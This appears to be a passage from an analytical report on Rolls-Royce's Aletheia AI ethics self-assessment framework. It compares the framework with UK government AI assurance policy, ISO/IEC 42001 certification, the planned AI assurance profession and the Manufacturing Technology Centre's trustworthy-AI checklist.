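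Searches for Aletheia by name found no independent evaluation or detailed independent criticism. The closest journal article is the three-page *Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy* (Hallows, Glazier and colleagues, 2022). It encourages cancer specialists to adopt ethics and trust frameworks for AI. Two of its five authors, including Glazier, worked for Rolls-Royce. Two others, Aznar and the oncologist Matthew Katz, had worked with the company on the cancer care version of the framework.

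Katz's interest seems to have been spontaneous. According to Rolls-Royce's *Helping guide AI ethics in oncology and beyond*, he contacted the company after hearing about the framework on BBC radio, and he liked how clearly it showed the data behind an AI's decisions. His recommendation, as a doctor in another field, was sincere, but he had not measured whether the framework made any system safer.

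A software vendor's white paper, OrchIntel's *Operationalizing Aletheia v2.0 at Runtime with IOA Core* (2025), is less useful. It advertises automated coverage of more than 65 per cent of Aletheia's "74 ethical assessment facets", but Aletheia has 32.

Researchers could test the worksheet by giving several teams the same AI system with known faults, letting half of the teams use the worksheet, and comparing how many faults each group found. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

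### QA4AI and safety-critical systems

MIT Technology Review describes QA4AI, Glazier's separate system for fully automated AI, as "proposed to assure" such applications, which suggests that it had not yet been approved. QA4AI is probably the same as, or at least overlaps with, the five further frameworks that Glazier described to UNSW Business School. He said that he had met three regulators and the Ministry of Defence, and that the regulators were "very positive". A positive response doesn't amount to certification, and outsiders can't judge how demanding the other frameworks are because only the ethics framework is free.

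TechInformed's report of Glazier's conference talk gives a more concrete example. Airlines traditionally replace certain engine parts after a fixed number of flights. Rolls-Royce uses AI to estimate the stress each part has undergone, so that a part under less stress can stay in the engine longer. If the AI underestimates the stress, a worn part stays in use. Glazier called this a safety-critical activity that "had to be approved by regulation and certification", and TechInformed reported that Rolls-Royce developed the five checks to show regulators that the tool was safe. In this case the company still runs the checks, but a regulator decides whether the results are good enough.

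## How later UK policy and standards treat self-assessment

Since 2024, UK policy has continued to include company self-assessment but has focused mainly on independent checking. DSIT drafted its own self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, but then decided not to publish it. It is now supporting a new profession of AI assurance practitioners. Companies can also seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

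DSIT's main documents from this period mention neither Rolls-Royce nor Aletheia, so any similarity to the framework is not evidence of influence. The Manufacturing Technology Centre's *Trustworthy AI Framework* (2024), a guide for factories, does cite Aletheia.

| Instrument | Who checks | Against what criteria | What the result lets an organisation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia Framework | The organisation itself | 32 facets, mostly without a pass mark | That it judges its own project trustworthy |
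| AI Management Essentials (unpublished after consultation) | The organisation itself | Questions based on existing governance frameworks | Nothing now; DSIT considered accepting it from government suppliers as a sign of baseline good management |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certification body | An international management system standard | That its way of managing AI meets the standard |
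| Planned AI assurance profession | Individual practitioners, perhaps including in-house staff | A code of ethics and a skills framework, both in preparation | Nothing yet; later, perhaps, that its assessor is competent |
| Manufacturing Technology Centre checklist | The manufacturer itself | Questions for six stages of an AI system's life | That it has recorded evidence for each stage |

### The 2024 guidance

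In its *Introduction to AI assurance*, the UK government accepted self-assessment for some purposes. A table in the guidance matches assurance techniques to what an organisation wants to demonstrate. For a company that wants to show it understands the risks of an AI system it is buying, the government suggested an impact assessment, with "(Self) assessment against proprietary framework or responsible AI toolkit". Aletheia is one such proprietary framework. For a company that wants to show good internal governance, the government suggested an assessment against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, carried out by a body accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The table also lists an accredited body as the provider in the self-assessment case, which is hard to reconcile with the word "self".

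The guidance also gives a fictional example that resembles how an outside company might use Aletheia. A waste collection firm adapts a questionnaire from a public toolkit, assesses the likely effects of an AI sorting system before installing it, and publishes the findings with its planned mitigations. The important difference is that Rolls-Royce lets each organisation decide whether to publish.

The government was stricter about criteria. It wrote in its guidance that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and by standards it meant those that international bodies agree by consensus. Aletheia counts as advice under that test, which is a little harsh, since the same guidance includes self-assessment against a company's framework among its examples of assurance.

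Risk probably explains the difference. The government thought that a low-risk use could rely on a smaller range of techniques, and that the need for an independent check should depend on the level of risk. Aletheia might therefore be enough for a tool that sorts invoices, but not for one that decides alone whether an engine is safe to fly. Glazier made a similar distinction when he developed separate frameworks for safety-critical AI. Following the guidance doesn't entitle a company to claim anything about its AI, because the guidance is not itself a check.

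### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, three years after Aletheia. As a management system standard, it covers how an organisation runs its processes. The organisation must set a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct whatever falls short.

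An annex lists controls, which are specific measures for managing AI. The organisation writes a "statement of applicability" saying which controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. Aletheia's not-applicable rule is similar, except that an outsider reads the reasons in a statement of applicability during a certification audit.

Several facets have close counterparts in the standard.

| Aletheia facet | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Main difference |
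|---|---|---|
| 4: changes to jobs | Assessment of impacts on individuals and society | Aletheia specifically requires early analysis with employees or their representatives |
| 12: source and quality of training data | Controls on data quality and provenance | Little difference in aim |
| 16 to 20: the five continuing checks | Control on operation and monitoring | Aletheia prescribes particular tests |
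| 30: a named business owner | Control on roles and responsibilities | Aletheia requires an owner for each system |

Aletheia is often more concrete about a single project than the standard is. But it lacks the external auditor, certificate and duty to correct failures that would make its results meaningful to people outside the company. It also has no equivalent of the standard's internal audit, in which a company checks whether it follows its own process across all its projects.

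To obtain a certificate, a company hires a certification body, whose auditors review the company's documents and then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. UKAS accredits certification bodies that it finds competent, impartial and consistent. Under government policy, organisations that want a third-party assessment of this kind should use a UKAS-accredited body.

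The accreditation system for AI was still immature in late 2025. According to DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was then piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. A customer who receives such a certificate should ask who issued it and whether UKAS has accredited that body for this standard. Customers can find accredited certifiers through UKAS's CertCheck service.

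Even an accredited certificate covers only the organisation's management system, not the safety or accuracy of any one product, which is less than many buyers would assume. If Rolls-Royce held one, an airline would learn that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but not whether the Intelligent Borescope finds cracks. Aletheia is more relevant to that question because it is used to assess a particular project, but it does not require anyone outside the organisation to check the results.

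An outside check on the borescope's AI would need a different service. DSIT's roadmap gives the example of a British Standards Institution (BSI) service that examines a system's algorithms, models and data sets to verify that the system performs as intended. The roadmap does not cover certification of AI products.

A manufacturer could sensibly combine the two approaches by using Aletheia's facets as its project procedure within a certified management system. The auditor would then have a reason to check whether teams complete the worksheet properly, but the certificate would still refer to ISO/IEC 42001, not Aletheia.

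### The government's unpublished self-assessment tool

In November 2024, DSIT promised a toolkit to help small firms assess themselves and a roadmap for third-party assurance. It published a draft of the toolkit, called AI Management Essentials, that month. The draft was a questionnaire about an organisation's processes for developing and using AI, not the AI products themselves. DSIT planned to turn it into an interactive decision tree and add recommendations for improvement.

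The consultation produced 65 responses, most of them favourable. The government response, DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, also records complaints that would apply to Aletheia. Respondents found some questions too technical or subjective. They also pointed out that a company which buys its AI often can't see the supplier's training data, so it can't say where the data came from or whether it is biased. Aletheia's facets 11 and 12 pose the same difficulty for a buyer. Many respondents wanted different versions for organisations of different sizes and roles, and Musiio's trouble with Aletheia's more expensive steps lends some support to that request.

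DSIT had considered requiring companies that sell AI to the government to complete the questionnaire. The overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that this would be a strong incentive to manage AI well, but respondents also wanted an audit mechanism to confirm that the answers were valid. The CDEI had earlier raised the same objection to self-assessment.

In the response, updated on 6 February 2026, DSIT announced that it would not publish the tool or require it in procurement. Its stated reason was that the tool was meant to serve too many kinds of organisation, so the decision does not necessarily reject self-assessment. DSIT plans narrower guidance for small and medium-sized firms that use AI. Such guidance could help a firm improve, but DSIT has not said that completing it would count as proof of anything.

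### From checking companies to training the checkers

In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT accepts that developers, users of AI and third parties can all carry out assurance. It considers third parties particularly important, partly because the public cares as much about who does the checking as how they do it. A team that completes its own Aletheia worksheet cannot resolve that concern, however well it does so.

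DSIT also acknowledged weaknesses in the independent market. It estimated that more than 524 companies worked in UK AI assurance in 2024, relatively few of them third-party specialists, and it could not say how good their services were. No UKAS-accredited organisation issued the existing certificates of skill in AI assurance. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A company that replaced its own checklist with a poor outside service could be worse informed as a result.

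DSIT considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, and accrediting assurance firms. It chose to start with individuals because the technical standards were too new for the other two. It warned that certifying a process too early "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist".

The roadmap also deals with outside assessors' limited access to information. They often can't get what they need because companies fear exposing trade secrets or have never kept proper records. DSIT's list of useful information includes training data, outputs, the algorithm, plans for monitoring and updates, and governance documents. A completed Aletheia worksheet could help by covering or pointing to much of this, though not the model's internal workings.

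The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 to begin building the AI assurance profession. DSIT convened it and BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, leads it, with Emma McGuigan as chair. Its initial term is one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI and grow UK assurance market*. The founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. Rolls-Royce is not a founding member, though techUK runs a separate advisory group for industry.

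The consortium's first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills and competencies framework, and a description of the information assessors need. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* explains that the code should set expectations for behaviour, independence and accountability, and that a professional register is a likely way to show who follows it. Because these criteria apply to assessors, registration would let them claim to be qualified but would not make any AI system trustworthy.

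The most important open question for Aletheia is whether the profession will include company staff. One workstream is to explore "internal vs third-party assurance", and BCS expects organisations to use in-house teams, outside firms or both. If the register admits employees, a company could have a registered practitioner sign off its worksheets. That would improve on Aletheia's present rules, which don't require the reviewer to have any particular qualification. The company would still pay the reviewer's salary, so the code would need to protect people who refuse to approve a project.

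techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for a September event, describes the consortium's main products (the code, the skills framework and the information map) as underway. Any professional certification would come later and probably start with AI auditing, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement. techUK argues that assurance claims are difficult to verify or compare across providers without common benchmarks. The results of Aletheia's five checks are difficult to verify or compare for the same reason.

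### The Manufacturing Technology Centre's checklist

The Manufacturing Technology Centre's framework of April 2024 also cites Aletheia. Its researchers reviewed more than 40 standards, policies and papers, and drew two diagrams showing which ones most comprehensively covered each principle of trustworthy AI and each assurance technique. Aletheia appears in both, misspelled as "Alethia", alongside ISO/IEC 42001 and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. The Centre also credits Rolls-Royce with observing that most frameworks describe what trustworthy AI is without explaining how to achieve it.

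This favourable judgement comes from engineers who had read the alternatives, but Rolls-Royce had a connection to the project. The acknowledgements list James Fortune of Rolls-Royce without describing his contribution.

The Centre's own checklist looks a lot like Aletheia. It has one column for items and another for evidence. Its question about whether the AI will cause a loss of skills is similar to facet 9, and its question about the system's value compared with a human is similar to facet 14. Other questions cover export-sensitive data and the person responsible for oversight. The Centre cites Aletheia as literature but does not say that it based the checklist on it. The question about lost skills appears twice, under safety and under transparency. Aletheia also has a duplicated row.

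The Centre arranged its questions by stage, from defining the problem to retiring the system, because it found that existing standards neglected the first and last stages. Its questions also require more technical detail than Aletheia's. Teams must define their success criteria before development, report measures such as precision and recall (the share of a system's detections that are correct, and the share of real cases it detects), and later compare forecast and actual benefits. These requirements would have made it harder for a borescope team to offer a time saving as evidence of better inspection.

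However, the manufacturer still does the checking and receives no certificate. The Centre's review suggests that this arrangement is common because internal teams can complete impact and conformity assessments with little outside help, while formal certification bodies for AI models are hard to find. The Centre also thought that ISO/IEC 42001 had technical and ethical gaps and lacked detail for manufacturing. Factories therefore have a practical reason to keep a project checklist even if they obtain a certificate.

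techUK's *Ethics in Action* may also cite the Aletheia Framework. The paper uses industry examples to show how companies put the government's five AI principles into practice. techUK's announcement of the paper mentions neither Rolls-Royce nor Aletheia. The framework could still be among the paper's examples, but there is no basis for listing the paper as a citation.

It is unclear whether Rolls-Royce still maintains Aletheia. According to the Centre's reference list, its researchers accessed the company's Aletheia page on 28 March 2024, so the framework was still online more than two years after version 2.0. No dated source shows a later revision.
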